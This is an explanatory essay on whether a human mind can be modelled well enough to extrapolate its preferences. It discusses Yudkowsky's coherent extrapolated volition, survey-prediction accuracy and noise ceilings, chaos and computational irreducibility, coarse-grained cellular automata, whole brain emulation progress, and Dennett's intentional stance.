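# Can a human mind be modelled well enough to extrapolate its preferences?

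## What extrapolating a person's preferences means

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want under changed conditions, usually with more knowledge or more time to think. Moral philosophers use the idea to explain what people mean by "right", and AI researchers use it to describe a goal that someone might one day give to a very powerful machine. Both uses require a model of the person's mind. It is an open question whether anyone can build a good enough model, and part of the difficulty is agreeing on what "good enough" means.

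In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who is choosing between two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but there is also a sense in which he wants box B, because he would choose it if his mistaken guess were corrected. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's "volition".

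Giving Fred box A follows his request but doesn't help him, and Yudkowsky describes this failure in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will later wish he had picked the other one. He wanted the diamond all along, and named A only because he guessed it was there. Had he known the facts, he would have named B. These descriptions agree in the diamond case, but they can conflict in others. A person can be content with an outcome they would have refused had they known the alternatives, so a test based on later satisfaction can give a different result from one based on informed choice.

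The case also involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. Predicting a choice means forecasting what Fred will do, which is to ask for box A. Someone who has noticed that Fred always takes the box on the left can predict this correctly every time without knowing about the diamond. Inferring a preference means working out what Fred wants. His request is weak evidence of this because it has several equally good explanations: he wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is, he likes the colour of box A, or he wants an empty box and knows that box A is empty. Extrapolating a preference means working out what Fred would choose if something about him were different, in this case if he knew that the diamond is in box B.

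Someone can be good at predicting a person's choices without being able to extrapolate their preferences, and vice versa. An observer who knows only that Fred will choose the left box can predict his choice perfectly, but can't tell which box he would choose if he could see through the lids. A friend who knows that Fred wants the diamond and that it is in box B can name box B as his volition without knowing which box he would have guessed. Extrapolation is therefore sometimes easier than prediction, because it corrects Fred's error and so doesn't require forecasting it.

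### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted the distinction to help him work out what a superintelligent AI ought to do, supposing someone had already learned how to give it a lasting goal. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the AI should act on the wishes that humanity would share if people knew more and had thought for longer, and should leave options open where those wishes diverge. A fixed list of moral principles would make its programmers' mistakes permanent, whereas CEV would let people outgrow them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website about AI alignment, keeps the proposal but warns that it is far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI. CEV requires some model of everybody, on questions most of them have never considered, which is far more than the rough idea of one man and one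 diamond that Fred's friend needs. This made modelling minds a pressing problem.

Arbital lists three core directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more thought and more self-knowledge. The two-box example illustrates more knowledge. More thought means time to consider further arguments and judge whether they hold. The 2004 essay gives the example of someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but who, given another week, would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. More self-knowledge, along with some added self-control, is harder to picture, and Yudkowsky returns to Fred to illustrate it. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Inspecting Fred's mind reveals that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the reason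 he gives is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he had less hatred, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also proposes extrapolating people as if they had "grown up farther together", so that the extrapolation includes how they would influence one another. He concedes that social interaction is "probably intractable for real-world prediction", but says it is no more so than a single person's volition.

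The Steve case requires a considerably more detailed model of Fred than the diamond case. For the diamond, the model needs one want and one false belief. For Steve, it needs Fred's hatred, his stated morals, the causal link between the hatred and the plan, and a forecast of how his character would develop. Yudkowsky stipulates all this by letting the reader look inside Fred's head, which he says humans cannot do. The verdict on Steve is persuasive because the story supplies facts that someone modelling a real person would have to discover.

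Yudkowsky names three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, that describe how an extrapolation can go wrong or become hard to use. One of them, spread, is how widely the possible results vary. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, settled but unknown, or too hard to compute. More data helps with the unknown facts and more computing power helps with the hard computations, but no improvement to the model helps with true randomness.

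Muddle is self-contradiction in what a person wants. A man is muddled about bananas if he would not want one if he got it, but would complain indignantly if he did not get it. A better model would not remove the muddle, because even a perfect model of the man would show the same contradiction. It may still be possible to help him, though. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, but Arbital points out that one could still offer all three at once and see which the diner takes, or at least make sure the pizza is not poisonous.

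Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once about box B, so the distance is short. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer. Those years could go differently and would then end in different code, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who wrote it. A ten-second conversation is enough for Fred to check the result for box B, but at long distance the person can no longer check it. Parts of a distant extrapolation can still be easy to get right when the rest is too hard to work out. Yudkowsky notes that even this Fred has relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system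 with paperclips.

### How much detail the model needs

The essay ends with questions from readers. In the first, Christian Rovner asks how to extrapolate what people would think if they knew more and thought faster, and whether this means collecting the wishes of present and past humans as a data set and extending the trends.

Yudkowsky replies that he meant a model of each individual mind, "in as much detail as necessary" to guess how the added knowledge and thought would change it. The model approximates an ideal procedure that would give the actual person the new knowledge, have them sit and think for a year, and observe their opinions after fifty years of growing up. He suggests that the approximation might be quite rough, because most of a mind's fine details may only add to the spread in the predictions, or may not match other people's and so drop out of what humanity shares.

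The reply turns a question of principle into an empirical one. Nobody needs a perfect copy of Fred if the details that a coarse model leaves out make no systematic difference to what he would want. But the reply depends heavily on the phrase "as necessary", and Yudkowsky gives no way to measure how much detail is necessary. He says only that the omitted details *may* average out. Someone who thinks chaos in the brain matters could answer that small details sometimes determine what a person would want. Even if they don't, the suggestion about shared wishes concerns the accuracy that CEV would need, so it offers little help to anyone trying to extrapolate one person's preferences. The essay contains no data on either point, and the data that exist come mostly from people who were trying to do something more modest.

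### Scoring a model of a person

Of the three tasks, only predicting choices can be checked directly. We can observe whether Fred asks for box A, but we can only infer his preferences from what he says and does, and we can't observe what he would want after fifty years of reflection. Most of the available numbers are therefore prediction scores, and the same model can do very well on one of them and poorly on another.

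The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of a person's answers or choices that the predictor gets right. It suits multiple-choice questions. For answers on a scale, researchers often measure how close the predictions are to the real answers, or use a correlation, which shows whether the two rise and fall together. A correlation can be computed across one person's answers to different questions, or across different people's answers to the same question. Suppose a hundred islanders rate bananas, rain and snakebite from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the island's average rating for everyone. Across the three questions, its predictions will correlate strongly with almost any islander's ratings, since nearly all of them like bananas and dislike snakebite. But the model is useless for predicting how people differ on any one question, because it cannot pick out the few who hate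 bananas. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) argues for this reason that testing whether a model distinguishes people requires computing the correlation separately for each question.

A score also needs a baseline, which is the score of a predictor given little or no information about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which in their study were language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions and told to answer new ones as that person would. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by its closeness to the person's real answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated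 with the real ones at only about 0.20.

The noise ceiling is at the other end of the scale. It is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people contradict their own earlier answers. The idea is common in neuroscience, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw score there mixes the quality of the model with the reliability of the recordings. For surveys, the usual method is to ask people the same questions twice. Suppose a model matches 65% of a woman's answers, and two weeks later she matches 80% of them herself. The model's score is then 65/80, or 0.81, of the ceiling. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to answers from a large American social survey. The models matched 68.85% of participants' answers and the participants matched 81.25%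 of their own, for a ratio of 0.85.

Such ratios overstate how much a model has learned about a person when a simple baseline already scores well. If the woman's questions were all yes-or-no, coin flips would match half of her answers, and the model has covered 15 of the 30 points between chance and her own consistency. If always giving the most popular answer would match 60%, the model has covered only 5 of the 20 points that knowing about her could add, though the ratio is still 0.81.

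A model could match her answers more often than the 80% of the time she matches them herself. Suppose she leans one way on each yes-or-no question and gives that answer on 89% of occasions, with independent slips. Two sittings then agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), because she can slip in either one. A model that predicted every leaning correctly would match 89% of her answers. Against that higher ceiling, the 65% model scores 0.73 (0.65 / 0.89).

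A model can also correlate with people's answers more strongly than their answers at two sittings correlate with each other. If an answer is a stable part plus noise, with variances S and N, the two sittings correlate at S/(S + N), while a perfect model of the stable part correlates with either sitting at the square root of that. Maier and colleagues note that researchers often mistake the lower figure for the maximum. Using a survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people twice, typically four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance in how individuals depart from the average answer is stable. The best possible correlation with those departures is then about 0.78, the square root of 0.61.

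All of these ceilings treat any change in a person's answers between the two sittings as noise. Much of it surely is, since people misread questions and answer in different moods. But someone who deliberately changed their mind after learning something lowers the ceiling just as much as someone who clicked the wrong button. To extrapolate preferences, a model has to predict those deliberate changes correctly.

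## Whether the brain's complexity rules out prediction

Some people think the brain is too complex for any model to predict how a person would change their mind. This objection has several versions, and each needs its own answer. The brain may have too many parts to model. Small differences in its state may grow until they change what the person does, which mathematicians call chaos. There may be no quicker way to find out what a brain will do than to work through every step it takes, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Finally, quantum physics may make some of what happens in a brain truly random.

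### The number of parts

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A fruit fly has about 140,000 and the worm *C. elegans* has about 300, according to the State of Brain Emulation project's *Research Report* (2025). The number of neurons is a serious obstacle to modelling a human brain neuron by neuron, but it doesn't show that the brain's behaviour is unpredictable. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but it's easy to predict how warm the room will be an hour after someone turns on the heating. A coarse model of the air uses a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, and ignores the individual molecules.

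The comparison with a gas is imperfect because neurons, unlike molecules of the same gas, are not interchangeable. Averaging over molecules loses little that anyone cares about, but averaging over neurons could wipe out particular connections that Fred's hatred of Steve may depend on. However, the variables in a coarse model don't have to be averages. The friend who knew that Fred wanted the diamond used that want and one fact about the boxes, and needed no information about Fred's neurons.

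### Chaos

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects to Yudkowsky's proposal, arguing that minds and societies are complex systems whose chaotic dynamics may make their development difficult to predict even for a superintelligence. For example, he thinks it is hard to tell how someone who has built their goals around a false belief would react to learning the truth, partly because their reaction would depend on how the people around them reacted. The same person could turn into many different future selves, depending on what happens to them and on chaotic processes in their own mind. There is more than one way to average these future selves, and the choice may change the answer. Goertzel would rather have an AI combine the goals and beliefs that people already hold.

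How much chaos hinders prediction depends on what one is trying to predict. A simple example is a procedure that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x), then repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879. The procedure involves no randomness, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 will get the same sequence.

Suppose a second sequence starts 10⁻¹⁰ away from the first. If we write x as sin²θ, each step doubles the angle θ, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). The gap between the two sequences' angles therefore doubles too. After 33 steps it is about 8.6 billion times larger, which makes it comparable to the whole range, and you can no longer tell from the second sequence where the first one is. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps, because a thousand is about ten doublings.

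Other facts about the sequence are easy to predict. For almost every starting number, half of the sequence's values are below one half in the long run, and about 20% are below 0.1. For about 95% of starting numbers, between 49% and 51% of the first 10,000 values are below one half. The tiny gap that ruins the step-by-step forecast does not change these long-run shares.

Rough questions don't always have predictable answers. Someone who knows the starting number to ten decimal places can still do no better than chance at answering "Is x below one half at step 1,000?" Extrapolating Fred's preferences therefore requires a reason to think that what he would want is more like the long-run share than like the position at step 1,000.

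### Computational irreducibility

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because nobody knows their starting state precisely enough. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that some systems would be hard to predict even for someone who knew their rules and starting state exactly. No formula skips ahead, so finding out what such a system does after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation. Wolfram strongly suspects, but doesn't prove, that the brain is like this, and he thinks it explains why human decisions seem free of obvious laws.

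If he is right, there are no shortcuts to prediction, but someone with a complete model of a brain could still run the model. A fast enough computer would finish before the brain did. The objection is therefore about how much computation prediction takes, and it matters most for extrapolations that cover decades of a person's life or the lives of billions of people.

Extrapolating without a time limit raises a harder problem. Wolfram connects irreducibility with undecidability. A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it in every case, and for some systems this is true of whether a pattern will eventually die out, settle into repetition or grow forever. If minds are similar, there may be no general way to tell whether a person's opinions would ever settle under unlimited reflection. Yudkowsky's example of fifty years of growing up avoids this problem, because one could in principle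 simulate the fifty years and look at the result.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether irreducible systems, whose exact behaviour can't be computed faster than by simulating every step, might still have predictable coarse descriptions. They used elementary cellular automata, which are about the simplest systems that behave in complicated ways. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under some rules the row soon stops changing or repeats itself. Others produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured that most of these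 complex rules are irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with a single coarse value, and looked for a new rule that would predict the coarse values. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. They tried many block sizes and many ways of assigning coarse values.

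One of their successes was rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns. They grouped cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine in a row three steps earlier. So a block has the value 1 only if it and both its neighbours had the value 1 three steps earlier. Rule 128 applies the same condition to single cells at each step, and under it a solid stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends. This makes it possible to predict when a long stretch will disappear without tracking the complicated small-scale pattern around it.

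Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them produced by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They didn't know whether they had run out of computing power or whether there was a deeper reason. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, described a much faster search and used it on every block size up to seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between pairs of rules, but none for those 16, and they left open whether any exist.

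The figure of 240 is less encouraging than it sounds, because a coarse description can be correct but contain almost no information. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. Under this rule, the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If we give a five-cell block the value 1 when it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise, we can correctly predict that every block will be 0 from the first coarse step onwards, but this ignores everything interesting that rule 110 does. Another of their descriptions barely simplifies anything, because it sorts the 64 possible six-cell blocks into 63 types.

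Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that their coarse-grained description of rule 110 is trivial, but later writers left this out. *Prediction* says that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) makes much the same claim and concludes that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. Rule 146 supports that conclusion better because its coarse-grained description is informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

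Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed an irreducible cellular automaton to show that such a system can have an informative coarse description. Each cell holds a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. The digits alone are a coarse description of the system, and they are easy to predict because the letters never affect them. A preference could be predictable for a similar reason, if most of the complicated activity in the brain had no effect on it. Finding out whether any particular preference is like this would take evidence from psychology and neuroscience rather than from cellular automata.

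In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the two physicists argue that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. That description may not include anything one wants to know. But they required an exact match for every starting row, and a model of a person could be useful if it were right most of the time. The 16 failures therefore don't show that comparable systems in nature can't be usefully predicted.

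### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could simulate a person perfectly. Readers often asked him what would happen if modelling people took so much detail that the model itself became a person, and he replied in part that quantum events would make the two diverge no matter how much computing power was used. He therefore wants an AI to predict only "abstract properties of the outcome", and only where it can do so with reasonably high confidence.

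It seems impossible to Yudkowsky that an AI could predict that someone will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now, but an AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition. If the results scatter too widely, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. Yudkowsky accepts that there could be enough spread to make CEV unworkable, in which case there would be no fact about what humanity "wanted" for the AI to act on.

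The example with percentages relies on groups being easier to predict than individuals, which is true only to the extent that people vary independently of one another. If each of a million people independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 80%. But Goertzel's objection was partly that people react to one another. If one early speech could swing all of them, predicting the group would be as hard as predicting the speech and its reception.

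Similarly, a random quantum event in one molecule changes what Fred wants only if something in his brain amplifies it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic. The brain therefore very plausibly contains chaos, which would make even an almost perfect copy drift away from the original. But brains are also noisy, and people have meaningful thoughts despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that a copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that met this standard might act differently from Fred, but only in ways that Fred could have acted.

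This is a reasonable standard for a copy of a brain, but it doesn't settle what Fred's volition is, because two copies could both behave as Fred might have and still end up wanting different things.

### When a small event decides what someone wants

The repeated surveys in the previous section give some evidence about how often this happens. People mostly gave the same answers when asked again weeks later, even though their brains had gone through an enormous number of small random events in between. If those events scrambled opinions the way the formula scrambles x, the second answers would have been unrelated to the first. Many preferences are evidently stable over a few weeks, but this is weak evidence about what would happen over fifty years, especially if people spent those years learning things that challenged their views.

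A preference is likely to survive small events if something keeps restoring it. Fred will want lunch after missing breakfast whether he spent the morning fishing or arguing with Steve, and he will want to avoid pain in nearly every version of his future. A small event is more likely to decide what he wants if the options start out nearly equal and choosing one makes him prefer it more. Yudkowsky mentions someone who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City. Suppose a cancelled flight tips this person towards Detroit. Ten years later they have a job and friends there, and they sincerely prefer it. If the flight had left on time, they would have come to prefer Salt Lake City just as sincerely.

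Mathematicians have a simple model of this kind of process, the Pólya urn. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few draws strongly influence where. Each urn therefore ends up with its own long-run share, whereas the formula 4x(1−x) leads to the same one from almost every starting number. Similarly, an adult's preference may be firm and easy to predict now, even though nobody could have predicted it when the person was a child. So the stability of Fred's preferences today doesn't show that anyone could predict what he will want after decades of growth.

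Asking a less specific question sometimes avoids the problem. The person in Detroit and the person in Salt Lake City probably both want to live near their friends, and neither would want their house demolished. An extrapolation could include those wishes and leave the choice of city open. This also partly answers Goertzel's objection about averages, because where the future Freds disagree, one can report how many of them want each thing instead of averaging them. But someone still has to decide which possible futures to include and how much weight to give them.

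Yudkowsky adds that a person's wish to be better could reduce or increase the spread. Perhaps a nicer version of the person who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions.

Chaos, in which tiny differences have large effects, is also easily confused with ordinary dependence on circumstances. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief of his tribe but might have become a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances. Below the post, one commenter claims that small perturbations can considerably influence human values. Someone replies that depending on many parameters "is not chaos", which seems right. Growing up in a different society is a huge difference, and many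 of its effects on a person are predictable. The example shows that a model needs information about the circumstances and that someone has to choose which circumstances to extrapolate under, but it doesn't show that tiny differences have large effects.

With a good model of Fred, one could test whether a preference depends on small events by running the model many times with slight changes and comparing the answers. This is one reason to want a much more detailed model, since it would have to be as sensitive to small events as Fred is. A coarse model that leaves out the cancelled flight, or the brain processes that such events affect, might give the same answer every time and make his future look more settled than it is.

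### Whole brain emulation

The most detailed model seriously proposed is a whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain in software. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. Extrapolation consists almost entirely of questions whose answers aren't in the diary, so an emulation would have an advantage.

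Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation doesn't need to copy everything. Software that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and how its processor handles them, but not the electric currents in its circuits. The roadmap considers several levels of detail for a brain, from large functional parts, through neurons and the synapses that connect them, down to individual molecules. A coarse model needs far less data and computing power than a fine one, but the modeller has to understand what each part does. A fine model requires much less understanding, since it would be enough to know the parts, their connections and the local rules by which they change. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards detailed electrophysiology, which means modelling the electrical behaviour of individual neurons quite closely.

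Nobody has yet confirmed that this is the right level. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. Candidates include the glial cells that surround neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Yudkowsky's phrase "in as much detail as necessary" leaves the same question open.

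Researchers have made the most progress on mapping the brain's wiring. They slice a preserved brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, there are now several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain. Scientists have also scanned the brains of several zebrafish larvae and are correcting the traces. The cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm wiring diagram to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

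A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or when a neuron will fire. Researchers can estimate both by recording from living brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons in the cortex, out of some 70 million in the brain, and use a slower signal that doesn't reliably show single spikes. Copying a particular mind would also require a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same individual, and researchers very rarely have both.

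Models of small brains already do some of what the animals do. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models of the worm, placed in a simulated body, reproduce specific behaviours, and that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. The fly model described in the forum post *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* had no body and treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. Even this simple model gets some things right, which suggests that the wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a fly's brain does.

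Existing models of the fly are still a long way from emulating one. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a stricter test for the worm. A simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and keep behaving like a real worm over time without building up errors. Because of chaos, it can't reasonably be expected to match every wriggle, but it should at least do the things that worms do about as often as they do them. Models that reproduce a few chosen behaviours don't yet meet that standard, even for an animal with 300 neurons.

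The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that such a project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars or less. Mammals are much harder. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting the traces by hand. At the same price per neuron, between $100 and $300, a diagram of one human brain would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion, so a human emulation depends on automating most of the correction.

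The lack of biological data is a more basic obstacle than computing power, and faster computers won't fix it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors. These simulations use simplified neurons, and they don't reproduce any particular person's brain, because no one has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. The main hardware limits are now memory and the speed at which processors can exchange data.

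Even a working emulation of Fred would not directly reveal his preferences. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that one could know all the parts of a brain and how they interact without understanding how they produce intelligence. Researchers would have to teach the emulated Fred new facts, give him time to think and ask him what he wants, much as they would with the real one. They could repeat this many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a living person, and so measure how much his answers vary. That would be valuable, but it would be an extraordinarily expensive way to learn what he would choose. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that one couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models.

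## How people predict one another with simple models

People routinely predict one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If Fred tells Ann that the film starts at seven, he expects her at the cinema shortly before then. He needs only a rough idea of what she wants and believes, and perhaps of how punctual she is. This model of Ann is much cruder than a brain emulation, but it can support simple extrapolations of her preferences as well as predictions of her behaviour.

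### The belief-desire model

In the everyday scheme that philosophers call belief-desire psychology, people do what they believe will get them what they want. To predict which box Fred will ask for, we consider what he has seen (two closed boxes), what he believes as a result (the diamond is probably in box A), and what he wants (the diamond). Asking for box A would get him the diamond if his beliefs were true, so we predict that he will ask for box A.

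The last step assumes that Fred is rational only in the weak sense that his action makes sense given his beliefs, which can be badly wrong. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) adds a person's general knowledge of the world and general preferences to the scheme. These carry over from one situation to the next, while particular beliefs and goals arise on the spot. For example, Fred will probably still like valuable things tomorrow, when his guess about the diamond is gone.

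People also work backwards from actions to the beliefs and desires behind them. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next one. Or she may be taking an erratic route to her original destination. An observer who settles on one of these explanations can use it to predict where she will go next.

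Extrapolation uses the same scheme with one part changed. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, where you find only lemonade. You imagine that your friend knows what is in the fridge, keep everything else about them the same, and conclude that they would want the lemonade. This works if your friend is thirsty, but not if they need the juice for a cake. The request is the same in both cases, so the extrapolation depends on identifying the desire behind it.

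### Why such a crude model works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. It means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational given both. The alternatives are the physical stance, which applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts, and the design stance, which assumes that it will work as designed. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the example of a person who sees a brick flying at them. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, but it is hopeless to predict this by following the light from the brick to the eye and then every signal from the eye to the muscles.

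Dennett explains the success of the intentional stance with an analogy to a printed picture. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars. A printer corrupts some of the dots at random. We can describe the result exactly by listing all 900 dots, or by giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. We can also describe it approximately by giving only the rule. On Dennett's definition, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list.

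Ignoring exceptions can make a description much shorter. If a quarter of the dots, scattered at random, break the rule, an exact description takes about 730 bits on average, even for someone who knows the rule. That is only slightly shorter than the full list, which takes 900 bits. But someone who knows only the rule can state it in a few words and get three quarters of the dots right. Dennett thinks people make a similar trade when they predict each other using beliefs and desires, accepting some errors to avoid an enormous amount of computation.

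His most striking example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Mathematicians have proved that patterns in this grid can in principle carry out any computation, so one of them could play chess. Such a pattern would cover trillions of cells. One could predict its next move by computing every cell through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out the best move for White, which a decent player can do in their head.

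The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or a stray cluster of cells may drift in and wreck it. Dennett accepts such errors because the description contains what an observer wants to know, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld require a coarse description to be exactly right. Even a vague prediction can be useful. Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves in a chess game. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three, so an observer can't reliably predict the move but has far fewer to consider.

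How much error to accept depends on the consequences of being wrong. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but each prediction takes him much more work. Jones may still get richer, because he has time to place more bets. Yudkowsky's purpose was to decide what to do with the future of humanity. Brown's approach looks more sensible for that, since there is only one bet to place.

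Dennett points out that philosophers who disagree about almost everything else on this topic agree that people's everyday predictions of one another are highly reliable. They include Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether. But Dennett gives no measurements of how often these predictions succeed, and agreement among philosophers is weak evidence. Measured success rates vary a great deal with the task.

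Dennett also thinks that when two interpretations of a person both predict her well, there may be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs. In his example, Jones and Brown each ascribe a sensible set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and both predict her well over the years. But their interpretations differ in places, and at one point Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Bad interpretations can still be ruled out, since defending them eventually takes absurd extra assumptions, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. But two good interpretations could survive every such test and still give different answers about what Ella would want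 if she knew more, which is awkward for extrapolation.

### Theory, simulation and habit

Dennett explains why predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed, but not how people make them. According to one account, people have a theory of mind, meaning that they know many general truths about how perception, belief, desire and action are related, and apply these to particular people much as they apply what they know about objects to a falling cup.

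The best-known evidence for this comes from children. In the standard test, a child watches a character put a toy in one place and leave. Someone else moves the toy, the character returns, and the experimenter asks where the character will look. Most three-year-olds point to where the toy really is, and most five-year-olds point to where the character left it. The older children seem to have a better theory, one in which beliefs can be false. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five, children also assume that people plan their actions to get as much as they can of what they want while giving up as little as possible.

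Some of this ability appears in infancy. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move towards a target. When the experimenters changed the obstacles, the infants expected the shape to take the new shortest route rather than repeat its old movement. Liu (2021) adds that infants in their first year keep track of what others can see and how much effort their actions take. She regards it as an open question whether infants combine these abilities into one coherent theory, so the experiments show only that people have the ingredients of a theory very early.

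The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that people often don't need a theory of how minds work to predict one another, because they can experiment with their own. To predict what Ann will do, Fred pretends to be in her position, decides what to do based on the pretended beliefs and desires, and attributes the decision to her instead of acting on it. He doesn't need to know how decisions work, just as someone can test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel without knowing any aerodynamics.

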